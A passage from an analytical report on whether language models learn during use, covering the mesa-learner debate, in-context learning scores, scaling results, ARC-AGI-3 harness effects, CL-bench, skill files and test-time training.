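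A commenter objected that a reinforcement learning program could update the weights after every step and so store anything the agent needed to remember between steps. The network would then do only the work within a single step, which the commenter wouldn't call learning. Hubinger answered that language modeling requires learning even within a single step, since the model has to learn from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. The commenter accepted this, imagining a future model that reads new mathematical definitions and writes original proofs with them, but added that this kind of learning might not need an inner reinforcement learning algorithm.

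The same commenter had another explanation for the bandit result. Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps, which may not lead easily from "the left lever is better" to "the right lever is better". Activations can hold running totals and change as much as the evidence requires. This explanation seems at least as good as Hubinger's for agents that play short games, because the game would often end before the weights changed.

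Both explanations make some adaptation in the activations very likely, but neither favors a general procedure over a narrow one. For example, a bandit player that only keeps four running totals does everything the timing argument requires. The argument is stronger when the context contains more information that the model couldn't have known beforehand, such as a long document on an unfamiliar subject. The number of weights matters to the argument only because the network needs enough of them to carry out the adaptation.

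Reinforcement learning over many environments should strengthen the pressure toward general learning. If an agent gets 100 tries in each new environment, one that adapts after 10 tries has 90 good ones left, while one that adapts after 80 has 20. With enough different environments, the agent can't store a good policy for each. The bandit agents show that such training can produce fast adaptation within a narrow family of tasks, but not whether adding more families leads to one procedure that covers them all or to several specialized ones.

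### What a general learner costs

Narrow learners need less evidence than general ones because they consider fewer possibilities. Gwern compared a program that only plays tic-tac-toe with AIXI, a theoretical agent that extends Solomonoff induction to choosing actions. AIXI can in principle handle any computable environment but is hopelessly inefficient for tic-tac-toe. Gwern estimated that specialization probably makes Dactyl's robot-hand network several orders of magnitude faster than the outer algorithm at adapting to a new hand.

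Bounds from probability theory suggest that a learner can become more general while losing very little accuracy on familiar tasks, so training on those tasks may work only weakly against generality. Suppose a general learner spreads its prior evenly over a million times as many tasks as a narrow one. On a familiar task, its total log loss could be higher by as much as log 1,000,000, or 13.8. A network that contains both learners can avoid nearly all of this extra loss. It could start with 99% of its weight on the narrow learner and 1% on the general one, then shift weight toward whichever predicts the current text better. On a familiar task, its total loss would be at most 0.01 higher than the narrow learner's. On an unfamiliar task, it would be at most 4.6 higher than the general learner's, however long the text.

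A general learner therefore adds little prediction error, and its main drawback is the room it takes up in the network. This is a better reason to expect size to help than the blurred boundary is, because a larger network has more room for a general learner alongside its narrow ones. But training will build the general learner only if enough of the training text is unfamiliar and storing more facts and tasks in the same room wouldn't reduce the loss more. Real networks may also not combine general and narrow learners this well, since training fixed the balance between memorizing and generalizing in the small networks.

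### When fewer independent layers learn more from context

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) tests networks that reuse their own layers. A looped network applies the same layers several times. A grown network starts shallow, and the training program copies some of its layers at intervals until it reaches full depth. The copies then train independently.

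In one experiment, each network read eight labeled images of handwritten characters and then labeled a ninth. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either find the matching example in the context or memorize the label. All the networks first learned to use the context and then gradually relied on it less. The looped and grown networks kept more of their ability to use the context than an ordinary 12-layer network, but they were worse at recalling labels from training.

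The researchers then reassigned the labels in every sequence, which made memorizing them useless. An ordinary 12-layer network learned to use the context later than an ordinary 4-layer network and the looped and grown networks did. All of them eventually reached close to 100% accuracy. In this setting, the extra independent layers delayed learning from context without improving the final result.

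The looped network's behavior fits the compression argument, since Hubinger and colleagues name weight sharing as one way to favor simple solutions. The grown network needs a different explanation because it ends up with as many independent layers as the ordinary one. Kapl and colleagues studied a grown language model the same size as an ordinary one with 3 billion weights. They found that 10 of its 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in its original four layers, so copying layers had spread an early mechanism through the network. The order in which a network acquires its parts can therefore affect how much it learns from context, even when the final size is the same.

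The image networks were very small and did only one kind of task. In the scrambled-digit experiments, a network could also be too small to learn a general procedure. Still, Kapl and colleagues' results are evidence against the assumption that adding weights always favors learning from context over memorizing.

### The in-context learning score

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured how much language models benefit from a longer context on ordinary text. Their in-context learning score compares the average loss at two positions. Written so that a higher number means more improvement, it is

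score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

The score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 during a short period early in training, while the models were forming induction heads. It then stayed at about 0.4, in natural logs, for the rest of training, which means that the correct token typically gets about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. After the jump, the score was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. Differences between models were also small when the score was computed from other positions.

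Neither size nor further training increased the measured benefit from context, but this is weaker evidence against Demski's forecast than it first appears. The score is the difference in loss between two positions, and larger models had lower loss at both. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.5 to 3.1 and a large model's from 2.5 to 2.1. Both score 0.4, although the large model predicts much better throughout. Olsson and colleagues found that most of the large models' advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, before the earlier of the two positions.

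That early advantage could come from faster learning or from better knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had also found that larger models improve faster over the first tokens, and suggested that they detect patterns from less context. Olsson and colleagues suggest that larger models know more about the world and so have less to gain from the context. The 2020 paper found that size improved predictions at every position except the first, so the advantage depends on having some context. That is consistent with both explanations, because a model can't use what it knows about French cooking until the text gives some sign of being about it.

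The constant score may also be due mostly to the nature of text. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that how loss changes with position depends strongly on the kind of data. Loss falls steadily through a passage of text or the frames of a video, but not across the pixels of an image. By contrast, the effect of model size on overall loss has much the same form for all these kinds of data. If every competent model gains about the same amount of information from the 450 tokens between the two positions, the score will hardly vary.

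The score also barely reflects the kind of learning Demski had in mind. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a new rule explained earlier in the passage, and a better learner reduces the loss on those tokens by 3. Its score rises by only 0.003. A large improvement in general learning could therefore be too small to notice in an average over ordinary text, where most of the benefit from context comes from names, topics and repeated phrases.

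Kapl and colleagues used almost the same score in October 2026, but averaged the loss over 21 positions around each of the original two. They had models of three sizes but compared each new design only with an ordinary model of the same size. Models of different sizes also received different amounts of training, and the largest used different data and a different tokenizer. The results therefore can't establish a trend with size, but they do show another weakness of the score. At the largest size, the looped model improved more between early and late tokens than the ordinary one, yet its predictions were worse at the end of the context. It had more room to improve because it started from a higher loss.

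### Do larger models learn more from worked examples?

Tests with worked examples can separate different kinds of in-context learning. *ICLEval* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has 12 tasks that depend as little as possible on language and general knowledge. In the copying tasks, a model completes a random string that appeared earlier in the text or finds the entry for a random key. In the others, it infers a rule from examples, such as a fixed way to reorder four words. The table gives the scores out of 100 for Meta's original LLaMA models.

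| Task | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string from ordinary text | 87 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Finding the entry for a key | 33 | 43 | 33 | 49 |
| Rules about format | 68 | 63 | 73 | 59 |
| Rules about order | 54 | 55 | 77 | 85 |
| Counting, duplicates and relations | 27 | 32 | 46 | 47 |
| Rules for changing lists of numbers | 42 | 47 | 53 | 58 |

Model size made almost no difference to copying from ordinary text, where even a model with 1.1 billion weights scored 89. Larger models did considerably better on rules about order and somewhat better on rules about lists of numbers. One list rule is to read the first number, N, and return the next N numbers. The elements of this rule are familiar, but the model has to find the right combination, which takes more learning than swapping two labels.

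The pattern may explain the constant score. If most of the benefit from context in ordinary text comes from copying and similar mechanisms, small models already get most of it, and larger models improve mainly on rules that seldom matter there.

Factors other than size also mattered, however. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights averaged 72, while the original LLaMA with 65 billion averaged 65. Changes in data and training presumably account for the difference. Size still helped within the newer generation, where the largest Llama 3 averaged 82.

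Chen and colleagues also tested several models at different points in training. Baichuan2-7B's average score on tasks that require learning from examples in the prompt nearly stopped rising after about 220 billion tokens, while its knowledge of trivia kept growing through the rest of its 2.6 trillion training tokens. However, its score on counting, duplicates and relations kept rising significantly. The smaller TinyLlama improved only slightly on those tasks, and the researchers suspect that small models can't keep track of enough earlier tokens. If so, a larger model might keep benefiting from data that no longer helps a small one.

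Other comparisons give a less consistent picture:

- *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models* (2023) measured how much an example in the prompt helped Meta's OPT models judge whether sentences have similar meanings. The gain was 0.46 points at 125 million weights and 8.88 at 2.7 billion, then between 6.5 and 7.2 for the next three sizes, and 9.35 at 66 billion. The example pairs a sentence with a one-word summary, so it mostly shows the model what form of answer to give.
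- *Small Language Models* (2024) found that five examples raised scores by 2.1% on average across eight tasks. Larger models tended to gain more, but on two of the tasks hardly any model gained at all.
- *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), which is mainly about how to choose examples, saw no specific pattern with size among GPT and OPT models ranging from millions to billions of weights.

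These results conflict less than they seem to. If the examples only identify a familiar task, a model that already recognizes the task reliably has little to gain from being larger. The benefit of size should be clearer when the model has to work out a rule from the examples, as both ICLEval and the earlier tests with meaningless labels found. Most of the models tested had fewer than 70 billion weights and are now well out of date, so these results don't show whether the benefit continues at the largest sizes.

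### Flat curves or sudden jumps?

Brown and colleagues trained a series of models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and plotted their scores on each test against the number of weights. In 2020, nostalgebraist and a commenter drew opposite conclusions from these plots about what to expect from larger models.

nostalgebraist saw two common patterns. On tests such as OpenBookQA and most of the reading comprehension tasks, the curve had mostly flattened by 175 billion weights, well below what smaller models could achieve with fine-tuning. On others, such as BoolQ and WSC, the results were too noisy to show whether size was still helping. Some tests looked more encouraging, including many of the translation tasks. But nostalgebraist concluded that most tasks showed no clear trend toward human level. If transformers were to play a part in human-level AI, developers would need a better way of drawing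 on what they knew, such as fine-tuning controlled by another system.

The commenter thought the same plots showed sudden improvements. Performance on BoolQ looked flat from 2.6 to 13 billion weights and then jumped at 175 billion. Arithmetic performance was mostly flat up to 6.7 billion and then improved rapidly. A flat curve might therefore mean that the models were still too small, and the commenter saw no reason to assume that transformers were unsuited to the task. If larger models kept gaining abilities that smaller ones lacked, the unevenness across tasks could even be evidence of general reasoning.

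nostalgebraist found this plausible enough to check the plots again, but saw only the random variation one would expect from tests with too few questions. That is a serious problem for the claimed jumps. If two models each get about 60% right on 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, so a gain of 10 points could easily be chance.

The spacing of the models adds to the problem, because the series had none between 13 and 175 billion weights. The last step was more than a thirteenfold increase, while the previous one was a doubling. An ability that grew steadily with the logarithm of size would rise almost four times as much over the last step as over the one before. On a plot with few points and some noise, this could look like a sudden jump, so the plots couldn't settle the dispute.

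Later work suggests that gradual and sudden change are compatible. Wang (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, across more than a hundred training runs with models of up to 6 billion weights. The loss on a given token tended to fall within a limited period instead of declining throughout training. These drops came at different times for different tokens, so the average loss fell smoothly. Wang could reconstruct the shape of the average curve from the distribution of these times, whether the amount of training, the amount of data or the model size varied.

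So a smooth average isn't evidence that each ability improves gradually, which weakens nostalgebraist's case for treating flat curves as a limit. But steps in predicting individual tokens aren't evidence for a jump in general learning, because a model that memorized one fact after another would produce them too.

### How the 2020 forecasts have turned out

Demski expected systems to keep moving toward powerful mesa-learners. That direction looks broadly right for one ability, since larger and newer models have become better at inferring rules from examples. However, not every measure improved, and the models changed in more than size. The results also don't establish that the models met his strict standard for a mesa-learner. He gave no measure or date, so almost any improvement would have fit his forecast.

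nostalgebraist's reading of the plots was reasonable, but flat curves for one series of models turned out to be a poor guide to later systems, which do well on many tasks that defeated GPT-3. Those systems don't cleanly refute the conclusion about transformers, however. It applied to models trained only to predict text and prompted with examples, and nostalgebraist explicitly allowed that additional training could get more out of them. Developers went on to add instruction training and reinforcement learning, so later successes can't show how far larger text predictors would have gone with examples alone.

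In the same exchange, nostalgebraist argued that even small transformers already had a noisy understanding of what most language tests measure, and that worked examples were a poor way to draw it out. If so, part of the rise in scores since GPT-3 may come from models making better use of what they already knew. The commenter's prediction that more weights would eventually bring large improvements on the flat tasks is just as hard to judge. The improvements came, but so did better data and new kinds of training, and nobody ran a comparison that changed only the number of weights.

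## How well do the systems of 2026 learn something new while in use?

Most of the tests described so far leave some doubt about whether a model learned a task or already knew it. Two benchmarks from early 2026 were designed to remove that doubt. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a system can learn the rules only by playing. In CL-bench, a model reads a long document containing rules or facts that were almost certainly not in its training text, then solves problems that depend on them. Frontier models did badly on both at first. By September 2026, one scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but only in a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning.

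### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, and the player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

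The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. The designers also used program length to check that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This limits how far a system can get by storing one solution for many games. They kept 110 games private, whose mechanics overlap little with those of the 25 public ones.

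The foundation reports that humans can solve every game, but no single person had to solve them all. A game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level on their first encounter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones. A machine that scores well below 100% may therefore still do better than an ordinary person.

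The score depends on economy as well as success. For each level it is

level score = (human actions / machine actions)²

with a cap for machines that beat the human figure, which comes from a fairly efficient tester. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes only a fifteenth of the total. The foundation also stops a run that uses five times the typical human number of actions on a level.

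In the paper's April version, the best frontier score at the March release is 0.50%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored 0.40%, 0.20% and 0.10%. By comparison, a model that finished every level just before the cutoff would get about 4%, and one that matched the human figure on the first of five levels and then got stuck would get nearly 7%. So in most games these models could not get through even the tutorial efficiently, and slow learning does not explain their scores.

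The scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on July 24 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under ARC Prize's standard conditions.

### Recognizing the wrong game

Before scores rose, the foundation's staff reviewed 160 replays of two models that had scored under half a percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common kinds of failure, including faulty task recognition. The models repeatedly mistook a new game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted actions on moves that would have made sense in that game. The nine-coin model made the same kind of mistake with a coin that wasn't on its list. A person may also think of Tetris at first, but will usually drop the idea when the pieces don't fall.

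The most common failure was noticing what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped the container in paint. It never worked out that it could reproduce a target picture by turning the container and then dipping it, and it scored zero on that game.

The third failure shows that a model can beat a level without learning the game, so early success can mislead an observer. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of another game in 37 actions with a false theory of what clicking did, because the level happened to be forgiving. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept applying its theory and never recovered.

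This analysis relies on what the models wrote about their own thinking, which may not be what determined their moves. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the staff ran it in another mode that prompted it for explicit descriptions. They also had AI coding tools do the first pass over the logs before a person checked the findings. I would trust the account of what the models did more than the account of why. <br>

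### One model, two kinds of memory

A language model plays these games through a harness, a program that shows it the current grid, passes its chosen action to the game and determines how much of the past it can see. OpenAI's staff blamed the harness for much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text a model produces for itself before it replies. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, this limit leaves room for only about 42 grids, and a game can take hundreds of actions.

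OpenAI's staff then kept the private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced the cutoff with compaction, in which the system summarizes a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product, the public games are the easier ones, and it gives no separate score for each change. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported the same kind of gap with Astra on private games. The foundation's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction.

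| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what they keep between turns, so the gap must come from that difference and not from the weights. Astra's weights give it the ability to learn a game but don't contain the game's rules. What it learns about the game exists mainly as text and stored reasoning, so it loses part of that knowledge if the harness discards some of this material.

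Demski replied that GPT-3 can rebuild what it has learned from the context at every step. That is right in principle, but these results show how badly it can work in practice. The old puzzle about a player with a secret number is also relevant, because a plan that a model forms in private reasoning depends partly on chance, and the visible moves may not reveal it. Once the harness deletes the plan, the model can make a new one, but it may differ from the first.

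Extra reasoning hardly matters with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% on the Standard harness. If that setting leaves little private reasoning to preserve, most of this gain must come from how the system keeps and summarizes the history. The foundation doesn't separate the effect of preserving reasoning from the effect of managing the history, or explain why Astra did worse on the Standard harness with low effort than with none.

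TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. But the 99.9% seems more informative about whether current systems can learn new games, because the harness behind it let Astra keep its plans between moves, as people do.

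With other harnesses, people do some of the learning beforehand. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games they had studied. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. The researchers had probably done much of the learning behind the first result themselves and then written it into the harness. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, rules out harnesses made for it but accepts general settings available to every user of a company's interface.

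### How much does Astra's score prove?

Astra's notes suggest that it did work out rules. It recorded objects, positions, mechanisms and unfinished plans in a compressed notation it invented as it went along. In a separate test with a code interpreter, it wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The models that mistook new games for Tetris rarely made a prediction they could check.

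Astra also needed little experience. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had equated action efficiency with learning efficiency. That holds only if experience is the resource we care about, because the foundation doesn't count reasoning steps as actions, so a system can consider a thousand possibilities before each move and still score very well. Astra was also much more expensive than the human testers. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

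It is harder to tell how far these games were from anything in Astra's training. The foundation's experience with its earlier puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, gives some reason to suspect that they were close. Each of those puzzles requires inferring a rule from a few pairs of grids. The designers kept the test puzzles private and made each one different, so a model can't simply memorize the answers. But a developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times. The training puzzles then cover this type of puzzle so thoroughly that the model has little left to learn during the test.

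The foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which referred to the numbers in the grid by the colors that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colors. This shows that ARC data were in the training text, but not how much they contributed to the score.

The same could be true of ARC-AGI-3 by September, since the public games had been available for about six months. The foundation says it tries to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark, but an outsider can't easily verify what went into a frontier model's training. Even if Astra had been specially prepared, it would still have had to discover the rules of each private game. Training on many similar games would make it like the transformers that learned to classify newly scrambled digits. That is a real ability to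 learn within a family of tasks, but it would be weaker evidence of the general-purpose learning Demski had in mind.

The games are also a narrow family in that their rules are deterministic, each has a definite goal, and a person typically finishes one in under ten minutes. The foundation seems right to call the result a major milestone without calling it artificial general intelligence. Since September it has no longer been reasonable to doubt that a language model can learn an unfamiliar game from scratch, as it was early in 2026.

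### Rules supplied in the prompt

CL-bench instead tests learning from new knowledge that someone has already written down. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts prepare 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks based on them. The contexts average 10,400 tokens, and the longest have 65,000. One sets out the complete law of a fictional country, including precedents, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others describe an invented programming language, an unfamiliar product or a set of experimental data.

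To keep the answers out of the models' training, the experts made material up, altered real material such as historical events or scientific definitions, or chose recent and obscure material. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts as a check, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so the weights are almost useless by themselves here, unlike in a trivia test.

Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was only about 12% in the category where the model has to find a pattern in data or work inside a simulated environment, instead of following rules given in the context. These scores describe the start of 2026. They may no longer hold, because stronger models have since replaced the ones tested and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose over the same months.

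The scoring is also strict, because a model gets credit for a task only if it satisfies every item on a checklist that averages 16.6 items. A model that passed each item 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a 17-item task only 42% of the time. A model can therefore score low on CL-bench even if it has learned most of what the context contains.

### What do the models miss?

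In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 satisfied 76.0% of the individual checklist items but completed only 22.6% of the tasks. They first tried twelve existing methods for finding relevant passages, reflecting on an answer or verifying it, but none improved the result by more than a point. The models already had the whole context, so it makes sense that better searching didn't help much.

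Zhong and colleagues think that the models mainly miss local requirements on the answer. In their example, a user asks for a log of anomalies in a stream of events. A rule somewhere in 40,000 tokens of documentation requires a particular warning label when an event number is skipped. A model that spots the gap has interpreted the events correctly, but it still fails if it omits the label. They classify 55.4% of all checklist items as tests of such requirements, 22.6% as tests of content, and the rest as unclear. The context contains nearly all the requirements, but only 23.3% of them can be inferred from the user's question.

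The paper's numbers support a weaker conclusion than the one it draws. It describes most failures as near misses, but only 281 tasks, about 19% of the failures, failed by a single item. GPT-5.1 also satisfied roughly 77% of the local requirements that the paper breaks down by type, almost exactly its rate for all items, so it doesn't seem to be especially bad at them. Local requirements cause many failures because the checklists contain so many of them.

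Zhong and colleagues tested a remedy in which the model first lists the requirements it can find in the context, then drafts an answer, checks the draft against the list and corrects it. GPT-5.1's score rose to 28.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 16.1% to 22.3%. When they gave the model a list from a different task, its score fell below the original, so the benefit came from the content of the list and not just from the extra work.

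In a later comparison, the lists covered 94.4% of the checklist requirements. So GPT-5.1 could extract and write down almost everything the task demanded and still fail about seven times in ten. Much of the remaining difficulty in CL-bench may lie in applying what the model has read, and a single score for "learning" doesn't separate failures to apply the material from failures to take it in.

### Does the learning have to last?

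All the learning described so far is lost when the context ends, so the next user of Astra starts with a model that has never seen the game. People disagree about whether this matters, as part of a dispute about continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills from experience. Some think a long enough context with good notes will suffice, while others think a system that can't retain what it learns lacks something essential.

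The term "continual learning" causes confusion because it can refer to learning on very different scales. The foundation's analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 uses it for carrying a lesson from one level of a game to the next, which Astra can evidently do. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test the kind of learning that makes an employee better at a job over two years.

Dou and colleagues are close to the first view. They see learning from context as the key to models that adapt as people do, and they propose improving this ability, which is still weak. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders argue for the first view on practical grounds in OpenAI's post about the two settings. Their model got much better over the course of a game, without retraining, once it could keep its earlier reasoning. They claim this only for long tasks, not for a career's worth of them.

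The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, by contrast, argues that reasoning models work well only in fields that their training covered and where a program can check the answers exactly. On this account, developers have to collect data and retrain a model before it can work well in a new field, whereas people can reason about subjects they know little about. The paper concludes that highly efficient adaptation leading to fundamental innovation is still far off. When it was written, the best score on its games was 0.5%. Astra's result weakens the claim about unfamiliar fields, although the games give unusually clear feedback.

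*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make lessons last while keeping the model's weights frozen. One copy of a model writes test questions about a document, another tries to answer them, and a third grades the answers. When the second copy fails, the system adds the missing rule or procedure to a short text file of skills, which it places in front of every later task on that document. On CL-bench, these files raised GPT-5.1's score by 4.7 points to 25.8% and GPT-5.2's by 3.2 points to 21.4%.

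A person can read a file like this, and another model can use it. Si and colleagues contrast it with training skills into the weights, which requires access to those weights and leaves nothing a person can read. But written lessons can become too specialized, as trained ones can. In later rounds, the question writer tended toward extreme cases, and the skills stopped helping with ordinary tasks. Si and colleagues therefore keep every version of the file and choose the one that does best on a sample of easy and hard questions, as an engineer might go back to an earlier checkpoint of a network.

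A system with its full history can in principle compute anything that a system with an updated memory could, which is a sound argument for the first view. In practice, no system can keep its full history. Summaries lose detail, the model has to reprocess its notes every time, and some skills are hard to put into words. Models also failed to apply much of the information in their contexts on CL-bench, even though the average context would fit many times over into the window that OpenAI used for the games. Longer contexts alone would not fix that. On present evidence, notes and summaries are enough for a task that takes hours, but it is unclear whether they are enough for one that takes months.

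### Changing the weights while reading

Some systems avoid the choice between context and weights. In test-time training, a program updates part of the model by gradient descent on the material it is currently reading, and then uses the updated model to answer:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; context)

Here θ stands for the weights before reading, θ′ for the weights afterward, L for the penalty on the material in the context, and η for the step size. An ARC puzzle with four solved pairs, for example, can provide its own training data. The program hides one pair, trains the network to predict it from the other three, and repeats this with each pair before attempting the real question.

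Test-time training did well in the ARC competitions. In 2020, the winner solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, test-time training reached 53.5%. In 2025, a team from NVIDIA won the competition on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with a score of 24%, using a model with only 4 billion weights. The team had also trained its model on many artificial puzzles, so the score reflects preparation as well as learning during the test.

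This is not in-context learning by this report's definition, because the weights change, but the calculation can be the same. The attention layer in the earlier regression example predicted 1.5 after the equivalent of one gradient step, with its weights frozen. A program that stored the slope as a weight, started it at zero and took the same step would also predict 1.5. The only difference is that the attention layer keeps the slope in its activations, while the program keeps it in a weight.

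Test-time training is as temporary as a prompt if the program restores the old weights after each task. If the program keeps the new weights, the system has a lasting memory, and what it does for one user depends on what earlier users gave it. It is still formally a conditional model, whose context is everything it has read since release, compressed into a fixed number of weights.

A system that uses test-time training contains a general-purpose learning algorithm, because it runs gradient descent on each new task. But engineers put that algorithm there, whereas a mesa-learner in Demski's sense is one that training finds without anyone designing it, so test-time training matches only part of his forecast. The skill files and OpenAI's compaction are also partly designed, although the model decides what to write in them. Demski's practical worry applies in either case. Developers test a model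 with weights θ before release, but if the weights keep changing in use, users will be dealing with weights θ′ that nobody has tested.
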